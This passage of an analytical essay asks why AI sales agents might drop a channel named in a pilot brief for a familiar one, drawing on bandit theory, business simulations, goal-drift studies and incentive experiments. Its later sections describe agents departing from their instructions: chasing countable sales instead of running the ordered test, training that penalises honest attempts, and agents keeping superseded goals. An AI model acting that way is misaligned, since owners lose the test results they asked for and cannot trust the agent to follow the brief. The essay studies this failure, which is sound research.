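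The models' choice of programming language was easier to change. The researchers tried three short additions to the prompt, such as asking the model to list the best languages and use the list to decide. With these additions, the top-ranked language became the most used in 23 of 30 cases. GPT-4o-mini had written the trading platform only in Python, but it used C++ every time when it had to make the list first. Because such short additions often changed the default, it seems unlikely to override a clear brief.

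Other results are less encouraging. When Blankenstein and colleagues reworded a model's general instructions, the tools it chose most often changed, but the bias remained. In *IDEAFix*, more specific briefs made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas still resembled one another.

One detail of a brief can also outweigh the rest in a model's response. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined the investment advice that leading models gave to different clients. The advice depended largely on a client's stated risk tolerance, while age, income, investment horizon and need for ready cash made little difference. If a brief asks for a phone test and also mentions winning customers, an agent might similarly focus on winning customers and neglect the phone test. This is speculation, since the study did not cover marketing.

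A pilot also involves far more decisions than any of these experiments. Suppose the brief calls for 300 contacts by phone, and the agent has a 1% chance of sending an email instead each time. If it goes back to the phone after each slip, about 297 of the contacts will be calls and the test will be fine. If it stays with email after the first slip, about 95% of pilots will switch at some point, and only about 94 contacts will be calls on average. A weak default could therefore ruin a pilot, but only if something keeps the agent on email after a slip, such as a note in its memory or an early reply to an email.

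Applying these findings to sales and marketing channels is an inference. A model can swap one weather API for another without anyone noticing, but a phone call and an email differ in cost, speed and how the buyer reacts. Most of the models in these experiments are also at least a year out of date. Blankenstein and colleagues found less bias in larger models, and Twist and colleagues mention early signs that coding agents working in existing projects use a wider range of libraries.

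### What keeps agents out

The evidence on access comes mainly from field observations. Tekofsky recounts that agents in the Village's first season struggled with websites designed for people, and that a viewer could spend hours watching them fail to press buttons. Some sites also tried to keep bots out, as Reddit did when it suspended o1.

Getting better at clicking won't give agents access to every site. The Claude agents refused to tick the "I am not a robot" box, a simple CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to block automated visitors), because doing so would have been dishonest. If the site allows agents, an owner could solve this by setting up the account herself.

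Other barriers come from a lack of resources. According to Tekofsky's review of 2025, o3 hallucinated a phone and a budget. An agent without a phone can't run a phone pilot, however familiar it is with phone sales. The merchandise sellers had no money for adverts, so their reliance on free articles is weak evidence of what they would have done with an advertising budget.

Simulations suggest that agents buy adverts when they can. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 ran campaigns in *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that offers advertising. The paper compared how well they managed their spending, so it can't show whether they would have preferred another channel.

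How easily an agent can use email depends on how it is connected to it. Tekofsky notes in her review that an agent able to send email through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools, might struggle if it had to click through Gmail. She expects agents that have trouble with screens to do better on tasks they can do through text or an API. Two firms could therefore give the same model the same brief and see it fall back on different channels, because one has connected its email system and the other its phone system.

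Difficulty using screens is becoming a weaker explanation for channel substitution. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested Gemini Flash models on four kinds of task, including finding a route through a 3D scene and picking out objects in a video. The agents worked through either the screen or an API, using the same model and the same underlying operations. Scores for the two interfaces were within four points of each other on every task, and the screen scored higher on two of the four.

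That is a big change from the spring 2025 models, which often couldn't press the right button. But the researchers had built the software for agents to use, and nobody was trying to keep them out. A forum that bans bots will ban an agent no matter how well it can use the site. For a pilot run in late 2026, the main barriers are more likely to be identity checks, platform rules, money and a working phone line.

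Access generally explains the Village's clearest switches better than familiarity does. The poverty campaign's agents tried Reddit before they moved to email. If familiarity had been the main cause, they would probably have emailed first.

Familiarity may explain some of the agents' behaviour in the Village at least as well as accessibility does. In the first season, agents spent so much time writing documents, progress trackers and reports that staff had to urge them to do something else. Blocked websites may have left the agents idle, but that doesn't explain why they chose to write more reports.

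The two causes can also reinforce each other. An agent that Reddit has locked out may record in its memory that Reddit doesn't work, and then avoid the site even after a human has fixed the account. This would look like habit to an outsider, even though it began with the lockout.

### Testing with equal access

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving an agent equally easy access to both channels and seeing whether it still prefers one. No published test seems to have done this with marketing channels. *BiasBusters* ran a similar test with software tools and still found preferences, but the model was never asked to use a particular tool.

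Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, came closer to the choice an agent faces in a pilot, because they let a model choose between two ways of working. They gave 309 desktop tasks to two versions of a small model, one that writes out its reasoning and one that doesn't. At each step, the model could either click and type on the screen or call a text tool, and both kinds of action appeared in one list in the same format.

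A tool was available for 230 of the tasks. The reasoning model called one on 55 of them (23.9%), and the other version on 32 (13.9%). For the media player VLC, a tool applied to 16 of 17 tasks, but neither version called one. Larger models may not do much better. Fan and colleagues report that *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), which introduced the tasks, found that even strong models called tools on only 36.3% of them.

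The models preferred to use the screen, even though it was slower and more fragile than calling tools. If ease of use were all that mattered, they should have called the tools more often. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models already knew the screen route and that nothing in training had taught them to choose the more efficient one. For the dental firm, this suggests that adding a phone tool to the agent's list may not be enough to get it to make calls.

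Lack of skill is a competing explanation. Adding the tools raised the reasoning model's success rate from 30.5% to 34.5% but cut the other version's from 25.4% to 19.5%. Even the reasoning model did worse in the word processor and the slide program, where it used tools most, so using them less elsewhere may sometimes have helped it. When the researchers rewarded tool use in further training, the share of spreadsheet tasks with a tool call rose from 3% to 33%, but accuracy on new tasks didn't improve. An agent could similarly make all 300 calls but pitch so badly that the pilot is a poor test of phone sales.

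A channel version of the test could use a simulated market. The agent would have one tool for emailing a clinic and another for calling it. Both would have working accounts, the same cost and the same delay. For calls, the agent would supply a script and receive a transcript. Researchers could model the setup on *MCPWorld* (2025), a testbed that lets them control whether an agent gets the screen, an API or both.

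The researchers would vary which channel the brief names and which one is hard to use. The table gives the predictions for each explanation alone, though both could be partly true.

| Channel in the brief | Access | If only access matters | If only familiarity matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Phone is hard to use | Moves to email | Moves to email |
| Phone | Both are easy | Makes the calls | Moves to email |
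| Email | Both are easy | Sends the emails | Sends the emails |
| Email | Email is hard to use | Moves to the phone | Keeps trying to email |

The top row is the usual situation, but it gives no evidence for one explanation over another. The bottom row might be the most useful for distinguishing them, because the familiar channel and the easy channel are different there.

Suppose, hypothetically, that agents make 2% of the planned calls when the phone is hard to use and 60% when both channels are easy to use. When the brief names email, they send 95% of the planned emails. Easier access would then have raised the share of planned calls made by 58 percentage points. Familiarity could explain at most the remaining 35-point gap between phone and email, since some of that gap might come from a lack of skill at calling. To measure the effect of skill, the researchers could run the phone brief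 with the email tool removed.

*BiasBusters* found that swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each set shifted about a third of Gemini's choices, so a fair comparison would need matching descriptions for the email and phone tools. Their order would also have to rotate. The simulated clinics should hold back their answers until the agent has finished, because an early sale by email could lead the agent to favour email for a reason unrelated to its training.

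Each run of the test would need a fresh copy of the agent. If 30% of agents switched channels under the phone brief and 10% under the email brief, researchers would need about 62 runs of each brief to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That many runs would be practical in a simulation, but much less so with real clinics.

Some channels don't fit the design. If the agent conducts a phone call through scripts and transcripts, the call is more like exchanging messages than talking live, so the test might understate how unfamiliar real phone sales are to the agent. And no tool can give a language model the same access to a trade fair as it has to an inbox.

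## Early success and too little exploration

Suppose the dental firm's agent has a working phone line and no prior preference for email. On the first morning it makes six calls and sends 50 emails. By lunchtime one clinic has signed up by email and none by phone, so the agent spends the afternoon emailing. It chooses email because email worked that morning, not because of its training or a lack of phone access.

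One sign-up is very weak evidence, though, and an agent that stops making phone calls because of it may never collect better evidence of how well calling works.

### Channels as slot machines

In the bandit problem, a player faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown average payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it. The player loses money by playing a poor machine, but also by ignoring a good one. A seller choosing among several channels has much the same problem.

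Write μₖ for the average number of customers that a week on channel k wins, and μ* for the average of the best channel. If the seller uses channel a(t) in week t, its expected loss over T weeks, known as regret, is

R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ_a(t)), summed over weeks 1 to T

The simplest strategy, the greedy rule, is to try each channel once and then always use the one with the best average so far. Suppose email wins exactly one customer a week, and a week on the phone consists of 50 calls, each with a 4% chance of winning a customer. The phone then averages two customers a week, twice as many as email.

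About 13% of the time, the first week on the phone will still bring no customers. The agent then compares an average of zero for the phone with an average of one for email, and goes back to email. Since it never calls again, the phone's average stays at zero. Over the next 50 weeks, the firm gains on average 50 fewer customers than if the agent had kept calling. If the agent also prefers email when the two channels tie at one customer each, the chance of dropping the phone after a single week rises to 40%.

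Early good luck does less lasting damage than early bad luck. Suppose phone calls bring in an average of half a customer a week over the long run, but three in the first week. The greedy agent would keep calling, and the phone's average would fall until email looked better. An agent corrects its estimate of a channel it overrates because it keeps using that channel, but it stops using one it underrates and so gets no new results that could correct the mistake.

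One remedy is to test for longer before comparing. After four weeks and 200 calls, the chance that the phone has done no better than email falls from 40% to about 10%. Another is to give neglected channels a bonus. Under an upper confidence bound rule, the agent picks the channel with the highest value of

x̄ₖ + √(ln t / nₖ)

where x̄ₖ is the channel's average so far, t is the number of weeks so far and nₖ is the number of weeks spent on that channel. The bonus grows slowly while the agent ignores a channel and shrinks as the agent uses it. After one empty week on the phone and nine weeks of email, the phone scores 1.52 and email 1.51, so the agent tries the phone again in week 11.

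A pilot is not quite a bandit problem, however. The bandit player wants the most customers overall, while a pilot is meant to answer a question. Even with the bonus, the unlucky agent spends nine of its first ten weeks on email. That may be sensible for revenue, but it would wreck a two-week test of the phone. So poor exploration can cause channel substitution, but an agent that explores well in the bandit sense may still substitute channels. (The best balance also depends on how long the seller has left to use what it learns.)

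### The same problem in organisations

Researchers described this pattern in human organisations long before AI agents were tested for it. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, argued that learning from results tends to favour exploitation, because its benefits come sooner and more reliably than those of exploration. A firm that improves its emails may see more replies within days, while one that tries the phone may wait months for a benefit or get none. March thought this bias could help an organisation in the short run but ruin it in the long run.

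Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, had already described what they called a competency trap. An organisation gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it keeps practising that procedure and never gains enough experience with a better one to make it worth using.

The dental agent could fall into this trap even if it judges its results correctly. After 400 emails, it may have a clean address list and a subject line that works, while its phone script is still a first draft. An accurate comparison of this week's results would favour email, but it would be weak evidence of how well the phone would do after 400 calls.

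Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described how a learner that repeats successes and avoids failures becomes biased against new and risky options. The learner stops trying an option after a bad start, so it never corrects its low opinion of that option. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. The bias is strongest against new options, because people often do them badly at first.

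This work is mostly theory and computer simulation, so it doesn't measure how often firms make the mistake. But the bias follows from the learning rule alone, without fear, pride or laziness, so it could also apply to software. Unlike these simple simulated learners, a language model can read its own record and notice that six calls are too few to judge by, though it may not act on that.

### Language models on bandit tasks

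An early test, now mostly of historical interest, suggested that models don't act on it. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among options such as coloured buttons. In a harder version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four did so 40% of the time.

A greedy player that tries each of those buttons once has a 35% chance of abandoning the best one immediately, which happens if that button gives no reward and at least one of the others does. GPT-4 often did something similar. In one setup it played 20 games of 500 rounds each, and in more than 60% of the games it chose the best button only a few times and then never again.

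Only one of the prompt arrangements that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried led to satisfactory exploration. In it, GPT-4 reasoned step by step and received a summary of each button's record, produced by outside software, instead of the raw list of past rounds. An agent that reads a long log of calls and emails is closer to the arrangements that failed. Still, the problem seemed to lie partly in how the model received its history, which a user can change.

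Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied Google's Gemma 2 models in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. The models soon settled on options that had produced good rewards and left others untried. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its record, even if that action produced poor rewards. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, mostly avoided this repetition but still favored early successes over untried options.

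They also measured the gap between the model's reasoning and its choices. When told to use an upper confidence bound rule like the one above, the model wrote correct reasoning 87% of the time. In those cases, it still chose the greedy option 58% of the time and the best one only 21% of the time. The programming models in the previous section similarly recommended one language and wrote in another. Schmied and colleagues narrowed the gap with further training that rewarded good choices, and the trained models explored more.

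These controlled experiments are good evidence that the tested models explored too little, but they are weaker evidence about how an agent would run a pilot. In a pilot, the agent is told which channel to test, but nobody told these models to test a particular button. The buttons had no meaning, whereas a model starts a pilot already knowing something about phones and dentists. The tested models were also small or are now several generations old.

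### CEO-Bench

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests newer models on a task much closer to running a real business. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional software company, for 500 simulated days. It starts with no customers and $1 million, and its score is the cash it holds at the end. The run ends early if cash falls below zero.

The agent has 34 tools for work such as setting prices, buying adverts and funding product development. It can also query a company database, which includes the advertising channels that customers came from. At the start of each simulated week, the software clears the agent's history and leaves only its instructions and a memory file that it can edit. If the agent hasn't recorded what it learned about a channel in that file, it has to work it out again from the database.

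There are 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each advertising channel brings in each group at a different rate, and the agent never sees these rates. In simplified form, the expected number of prospective customers from one group on one day is

λ = m × (Σ x_c L_c / x₀ + w)

Here x_c is the spending on channel c for that group, and L_c is the number of prospects the channel brings in at a reference spending level, x₀. Word of mouth from existing customers adds w. The multiplier m combines the company's reputation, the season, the state of the economy and other conditions. The simulator then draws the actual number of prospects from a Poisson distribution with mean λ.

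A single day's results are a poor guide to which channel is better. If one channel brings in four prospects a day on average and another brings in three, the weaker channel will do at least as well on about 43% of days.

An agent can also mistake a change in the multiplier for a difference between channels. The multiplier applies to all channels alike, so an agent can compare two of them fairly by running both for the same group in the same week. If the agent runs them one after the other, a better economy or a rising reputation can make the later channel look stronger. An agent that starts advertising just before a surge in demand might credit its first channel with the surge and see no reason to try another.

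Chen and colleagues measured how well agents uncovered the hidden rates by calculating the share of advertising money for each group that went to that group's best channel. Random guessing would put 20% there. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 did better than that, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse.

A score below 20% more likely reflects chance, or wrong assumptions about where a group of customers can be found, than an agent stuck on the first channel that worked. An agent that picked a channel at random and never left it would score 20% on average, and one that let early results guide it should do slightly better. The three low scorers also had little time to learn, since all of their runs ended in bankruptcy by day 160. An agent that explores thoroughly spends some money on poor channels while it learns, which lowers its score. The score therefore reflects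 how much an agent found out and then used, rather than how much it explored.

The agents' own memos and the range of tools they used provide more direct evidence on exploration. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models explore a wider range of strategies. The table shows the four models whose best runs they describe in most detail.

| Model | Bankrupt runs | Cash after best run | Course of the best run |
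|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63 million | Kept adjusting its strategy late into the run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31 million | Grew very fast, then ran its customer base down to zero by day 420 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40 million | Explored broadly, then became passive once it had a cash cushion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $0.07 million | Narrowed early to cutting spending and protecting cash |

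Opus 4.8 best fits the idea that early success ends exploration, because it became passive after things had gone well. Opus 4.7 narrowed its exploration without having had much success, which looks more like caution.

The link between exploring and earning is tentative. The claim about exploration is based on the best runs of the three Claude models, and an agent that uses many tools isn't necessarily trying many channels. Earning more could also lead to more exploring, since a company with millions in the bank can afford to experiment. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol earned almost as much as Fable 5 with a very different strategy, though it went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. Every run used the same random seed, so the results come from a single simulated world.

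The software around the model matters too. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 through the coding product Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse. The researchers suspect that instructions written for software engineering caused this. If a firm gives a sales pilot to a coding agent, the agent might explore less than its underlying model can.

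### When concentrating pays

The best result in CEO-Bench came from a fixed rule that used no language model and did no exploring. It ended with $15.76 million, about 25% more than Fable 5's best run. The rule served one customer group throughout. It spent $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, another $750 a day on advertising to it. It did no market research and never changed its prices.

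An agent that had picked one group and one channel early and ignored the rest could have beaten every model in the study, which on its face is a strong argument against exploration.

But Chen and colleagues had already done the exploring for the rule. They tried 24 versions, combining two price lists, two ways of choosing customers, three levels of spending and two cash limits. They ran each version for the full 500 days in the same simulated world and kept the best. They also had the rule advertise on the group's best channel according to the simulator's own table, which the agents couldn't see. The agents had to find that channel during the run and bear the losses from their mistakes.

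The result therefore shows how much a seller can earn by concentrating once it knows where to concentrate. In the dental example, a seller using the rule is like a firm that has already run its phone pilot and seen how it turned out.

*Business Arena* offers a fairer comparison between strategies written by people and AI models. The researchers wrote several strategies for its simulated shop, using only information that the agents could also see. The most successful one estimates demand for each product and profit on each sales channel, updates these estimates as sales come in, and uses them to adjust prices, advertising and stock. Starting from $80,000, it reached $436,195, while the best model averaged $188,488 over ten runs.

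Unlike the greedy rule, this strategy keeps revising its estimates after the first good result. But its designers knew how the arena worked, so it is not an example of what an uninformed person would achieve. It also differed from the models in many ways besides how it learned.

The same study shows that a model can change its approach when it is clearly in trouble. By day 19 of one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped its script, sold off the slow products, paused its advertising and reset its prices. An agent running a phone pilot gets no such warning if emails keep bringing in customers, because the figures look healthy and nothing prompts it to ask what results phone calls might have brought.

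Concentrating early can also be right when a relationship improves with use. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated start-up for a year, taking contracts from a range of clients. Each completed contract builds trust with that client, which can cut the work on later contracts by up to half. It also slightly reduces trust with every other client. The most successful models settled on one or two clients early and kept building trust with them, while models that spread their work widely never got this reduction in work and could not cover their payroll.

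The winners had a good reason to stay with their first clients, because loyalty makes the work cheaper in this simulation. The models still had to choose well, because about a third of the clients were hostile. These clients offered attractive pay and then inflated the work until the agent was almost certain to miss the deadline. Half of the models accepted contracts from hostile clients at a higher rate than those clients' share of the market. The agent's notes contained a list of clients to favour in only 6 of 30 runs.

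Staying with an early winner is therefore not a mistake in itself, unless the owner has ordered a test of something else.

### First choices that stay

An agent may also keep its first choice without any sign that it was a good one. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each. The agents started with ¥100,000, bargained with suppliers, set prices and shipped orders.

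The clearest example is the agents' choice of shipping speed. Fast delivery doubled the freight cost and reduced returns by a quarter, so an agent had good reason to try both speeds and compare. But in 72 of the 88 runs that sold anything, the agent sent at least 98% of its orders at one speed.

For half of the models, the share of fast deliveries also varied by more than 30 percentage points from run to run. A model with a fixed preference from training would presumably choose the same speed each time. These models seem to have picked a speed more or less arbitrarily in each run and then stuck with it. The researchers also concluded that the choice looked more like chance than policy.

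If channels work the same way, two copies of an agent with the same brief could settle on different fallback channels, depending on which one each happened to try first. But shipping speed is a minor setting, and choosing a channel takes more thought. The result shows that agents persisted with their first choice, but not that success caused them to, because both speeds got the goods to the customer.

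Prices followed a similar pattern. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 cases in which an agent bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. They measured how much more each repeat order cost than the lowest price the agent had already paid, and divided this by what the difference would have been if the same prices had come in random order. A ratio of 1 means the agent did no better than random order, and a higher ratio means it did worse.

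Sixteen of the 18 models scored above 1, and the median was 1.369. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (0.834) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.918) did better than chance. An agent that accepts an early price as normal and stops pushing for a better one would be expected to have a high ratio.

The agents also went back to suppliers that cheated them. Of 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved an item and supplier that the agent dealt with at least twice. When a bad batch arrived, the agent got no message identifying the supplier, so it had to trace the loss itself. An owner has a similar problem when a report doesn't show which channel brought in each customer.

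Fan and colleagues couldn't tell why the agents learned so little. The software deletes the oldest parts of an agent's history when it gets too long, which can remove the record of a good price. The agents could have saved facts like this in permanent notes, but only 2.1% of their actions involved the notes. The model itself doesn't change during a run, so an agent can improve only by reasoning about its own record.

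In a loosely similar case, a games contest in the AI Village, agents that worked without shared information kept the first game they found. They couldn't see other agents' results, which might have given them a reason to switch. This is weak evidence about early success, because the agents may have kept their first game because it was one of the few they could operate.

### What a long record does

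The dental firm has always found its customers by email, so its agent may start the phone pilot with a long record of email campaigns in its context. Experiments on goal drift suggest that such a record can influence an agent even if nobody tells it to continue the earlier work.

In *Technical Report*, agents managed a simulated investment fund whose real goal was to cut carbon emissions. They were instructed to pursue profit first and switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase, then watched the agents over the next ten steps.

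The paper measures drift in two ways. Drift through action is the drop, relative to a normal run, in the share of available money that the agent puts into low-emission stocks. If that share is normally 80% and falls to 60%, drift is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the portfolio, relative to a normal run, that remains in the old, high-profit stocks at the end.

Agents drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched almost perfectly after 64. Agents consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. Some bought the right new stocks but didn't sell the old ones. A sales agent might similarly start its calls on time but leave last month's email campaign running.

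To test whether distance from the original instructions caused the drift, the researchers then replaced the profit phase with a message of the same length that repeated one fragment of text. Drift mostly fell to low levels. In another test, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced the agent's own actions with random text, and drift rose with the number of such examples. The agents seemed to be copying the pattern of their earlier responses. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

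The four models in that study date from 2024. The newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* mostly resisted pressure to change goals but often drifted after taking over a weaker agent's record. The pressure included praise for agents that gave in, which is fairly similar to an early success on the wrong channel.

In one test of inherited drift, GPT-4o mini had a temporary goal for 32 steps, then continued for ten more steps before another model took over. Most of the newer models could name the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell the investments GPT-4o mini had left them. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

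A model's own record could have the same effect. The researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting mostly switched. But nobody had pointed out the new instructions to the models, and an owner who announces a phone pilot would give a much clearer signal.

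The effect also depended on the task. When the researchers had the models prioritize patients in a simulated emergency room, most recovered well from an inherited record. They suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund, with fewer tools and possible actions. A sales pilot is probably more like the fund, since it involves many tools and old work that keeps running, but nobody has tested that.

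None of these experiments isolates the effect of early success on a channel. The equal-access test in the previous section, which holds back every reply, could do so if researchers let one simulated clinic sign up by email on the first morning in a randomly chosen half of the runs. Every agent would be told to make 300 calls. If agents averaged 250 calls without the early customer and 100 with it, the early customer would have reduced the average by 150 calls. A third group could get its early customer by phone, to show whether early success draws agents to any channel or only to email.

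## Reward for visible results

Suppose the dental firm's agent has a working phone line, no habit of emailing and no early customers from either channel. It could still have a reason to switch from calling to emailing, because somebody will count the customers it wins. If all 300 calls would win no clinics and 400 emails would win nine, the agent gets a higher count by emailing, even though only the calls would do what the owner asked.

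Many untried channels turn out not to work, so an honest pilot often brings in no customers. That result is useful to the owner but adds nothing to a count of customers, so an agent that aims for a high count will tend to move to a channel where customers appear. Unlike the greedy agent in the previous section, which dropped the phone because of bad luck, this agent could judge the phone's prospects perfectly and still avoid testing it.

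Countable results can affect the agent in two ways. A developer can reward them during training, which changes the model and affects every job it does afterwards, and the owner can't undo that change. The owner or another operator can also set a sales target in the agent's instructions, which affects only the job at hand and is easy to delete.

### How the evaluation period changes the best choice

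Suppose a known channel brings 2 sales a week. An untried channel has a 10% chance of bringing 6 a week and otherwise brings none, and a one-week test reveals which. The expected sales in the test week are 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, which is 1.4 fewer than the known channel would bring.

In later weeks, the firm uses the new channel if it works and goes back to the known one if it doesn't. A working channel adds 4 sales a week, so a 10% chance of finding one is worth 0.4 sales a week. Over T weeks, testing first changes expected sales by

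G(T) = −1.4 + 0.4 × (T − 1)

| Weeks that count | Expected change in sales from testing first |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 |
| 2 | −1.0 |
| 4 | −0.2 |
| 5 | +0.2 |
| 10 | +2.2 |
| 52 | +19.0 |

If the owner judges the agent on two weeks of sales, its best choice is to skip the test and use the known channel. But if she plans to stay in business for a year, she can expect to gain 19 sales from the test. The agent's calculation is correct, but it covers too short a period.

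A longer test needs a longer evaluation period. If it took four weeks to find out whether the channel works, testing would be worthwhile only after 18 weeks.

A fixed target can discourage testing even when the period is long enough for testing to raise average sales. Over ten weeks, the known channel brings 20 sales. Testing first brings 60 if the new channel works and 18 if it doesn't, for an average of 22.2. An agent that wants the highest average should therefore test, but one with a target of 20 sales should not, because it would miss the target nine times out of ten. With a target of 30, which the known channel can't reach, the agent could succeed only by testing.

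The owner can also change which weeks count. If she counts only the second week of a two-week period, an agent that tests first can expect 2.4 sales in that week, compared with 2 for an agent that doesn't. Testing is then the better choice, even though she still judges the agent after two weeks.

### Paying people to explore

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out how an employer should pay someone to try new methods. His model has two periods. In each, the worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success p₁, try a new method with an unknown chance p₂, or shirk. The new method looks worse at first, but one success would make it look better than the conventional one:

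E[p₂] < p₁ < E[p₂ | success]

Ordinary performance pay rewards success in both periods, so it encourages the worker to use the conventional method in the first. Manso's best contract for exploration pays nothing for an early success and rewards the worker later instead. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for an early failure. Under this contract, a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. *Incentives for Innovation*, Manso's plain-language summary of this work, cites academic tenure as a real example of protection for people who fail.

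Manso also shows that an employer who can only offer pay one period at a time may be unable to get the worker to explore at all if the new method takes enough extra effort. Rewarding early success then encourages the worker to use the conventional method, and rewarding early failure encourages shirking.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory on people running a computerised lemonade stand. Over 20 periods, each person chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of lemon and sugar. In a letter, the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and said they had never tried selling elsewhere. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe.

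The researchers randomly assigned people to pay schemes. One group received a fixed wage, another received half of all its profits, and a third received half of its profits from the last ten periods only.

| Pay scheme | People | Location choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | People at the school in the final period | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% | 102 francs |
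| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | 96 francs |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | 47 | 82% | 80% | 111 francs |

People paid a share of their profits from every period lost income whenever an experiment went badly, so they tended to fine-tune the previous manager's recipe. Those paid only for the last ten periods could fail early without losing income, and what they learned raised their pay later. People on the fixed wage also lost no income when they failed, but they had less reason to take care. Only 55% of them kept careful track of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those paid for late results.

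Ederer and Manso then added a rule to the late-results scheme that ended the experiment early for anyone who earned less than 800 francs in the first ten periods. The share of early choices outside the business district fell from 82% to 47%, and only 45% of those who met the cut-off finished at the school. When people who missed the cut-off were compensated with 250 francs, these figures rose to 59% and 65%.

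People might also take a pay scheme as a hint about the best strategy. To check this, the researchers showed 70 more people both profit-based schemes and had them roll a die to decide which one applied. The late-results scheme still led 69% of people to the school, compared with 39% under the other scheme.

A second experiment was closer to the two-week sales example. Thirty people chose which of two mountains to search for gold in each of two periods. The first mountain paid 100 nuggets half the time. The second had a 35% chance of paying 100 nuggets in both periods and otherwise paid nothing. Trying the second mountain first yields slightly more gold on average, 102.5 nuggets against 100. Only 9 of the 30 people tried it first when they earned a share of all the gold, compared with 24 when they earned a share of only the second period's gold.

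Late rewards were a poor choice when the second mountain had only a 5% chance of being rich. More than half of the people then stayed at home in the first period, and the employer would have earned more by sharing all the gold. The scheme therefore works best when the untried option has a reasonable chance of success.

The experiment assigned pay schemes at random, so this is good evidence that the schemes changed how much these people explored. Other groups might not respond as strongly. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, listed a replication in Shanghai and Massachusetts as ongoing in March 2026. The experiment also measured the lemonade sellers' willingness to explore without being told to test the school, whereas an agent in a phone pilot has been told to test the phone.

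### Rewards during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. In the outcome-based version, only the final result earns a score. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's score. Training makes an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

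Suppose a developer trained an agent on simulated phone sales pilots and gave each attempt a score of 1 if any customer signed up and 0 otherwise. In a group of four attempts, three switch to email and win customers, and one makes all the calls and wins none. The average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +0.58 for each attempt that switched and −1.73 for the honest one. Training would make honest attempts rarer, even if the developer didn't intend it. If the score instead depended on making the calls, training would favour the honest attempt.

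This example is invented, and developers rarely disclose whether they train on sales tasks. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a report on a Claude model that ran a small shop in the company's office, mentions rewarding sound business decisions in training only as a future possibility. Most of the evidence on training therefore comes from other tasks.

The most relevant experiment is by Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*. They placed agents in three text-based worlds: a household, a science lab and a crafting game. The agents' only task was to explore and gather as much useful information as they could within 100 steps. The researchers then measured what share of a list of places, objects and other facts each agent had discovered.

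Outcome-based training on ordinary tasks made two small models worse at exploring. Coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B did worse partly because it stopped sooner. In the science lab, its average fell from 63 steps to 7. This is a little like a pilot of a new channel, because the agents had been told to explore and did less of it after training on results, but they had no familiar channel to fall back on.

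Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that this kind of narrowing can spread from one problem to another. They trained models on maths questions and rewarded only correct final answers. The models began to give fewer distinct answers, even to questions they had never solved. Those questions had earned no reward, so the narrowing must have come from the ones the models could already solve. Training on successful email campaigns might likewise make an agent try fewer approaches on the phone, though sales is very different from maths.

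Training can also make an agent better at earning reward without making it better at testing new options. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on bandit tasks lost less reward than before, but their strategies were short-sighted and greedy. The paper attributes this to exploration being rare in the training data, where the much more common examples of exploitation outweigh it.

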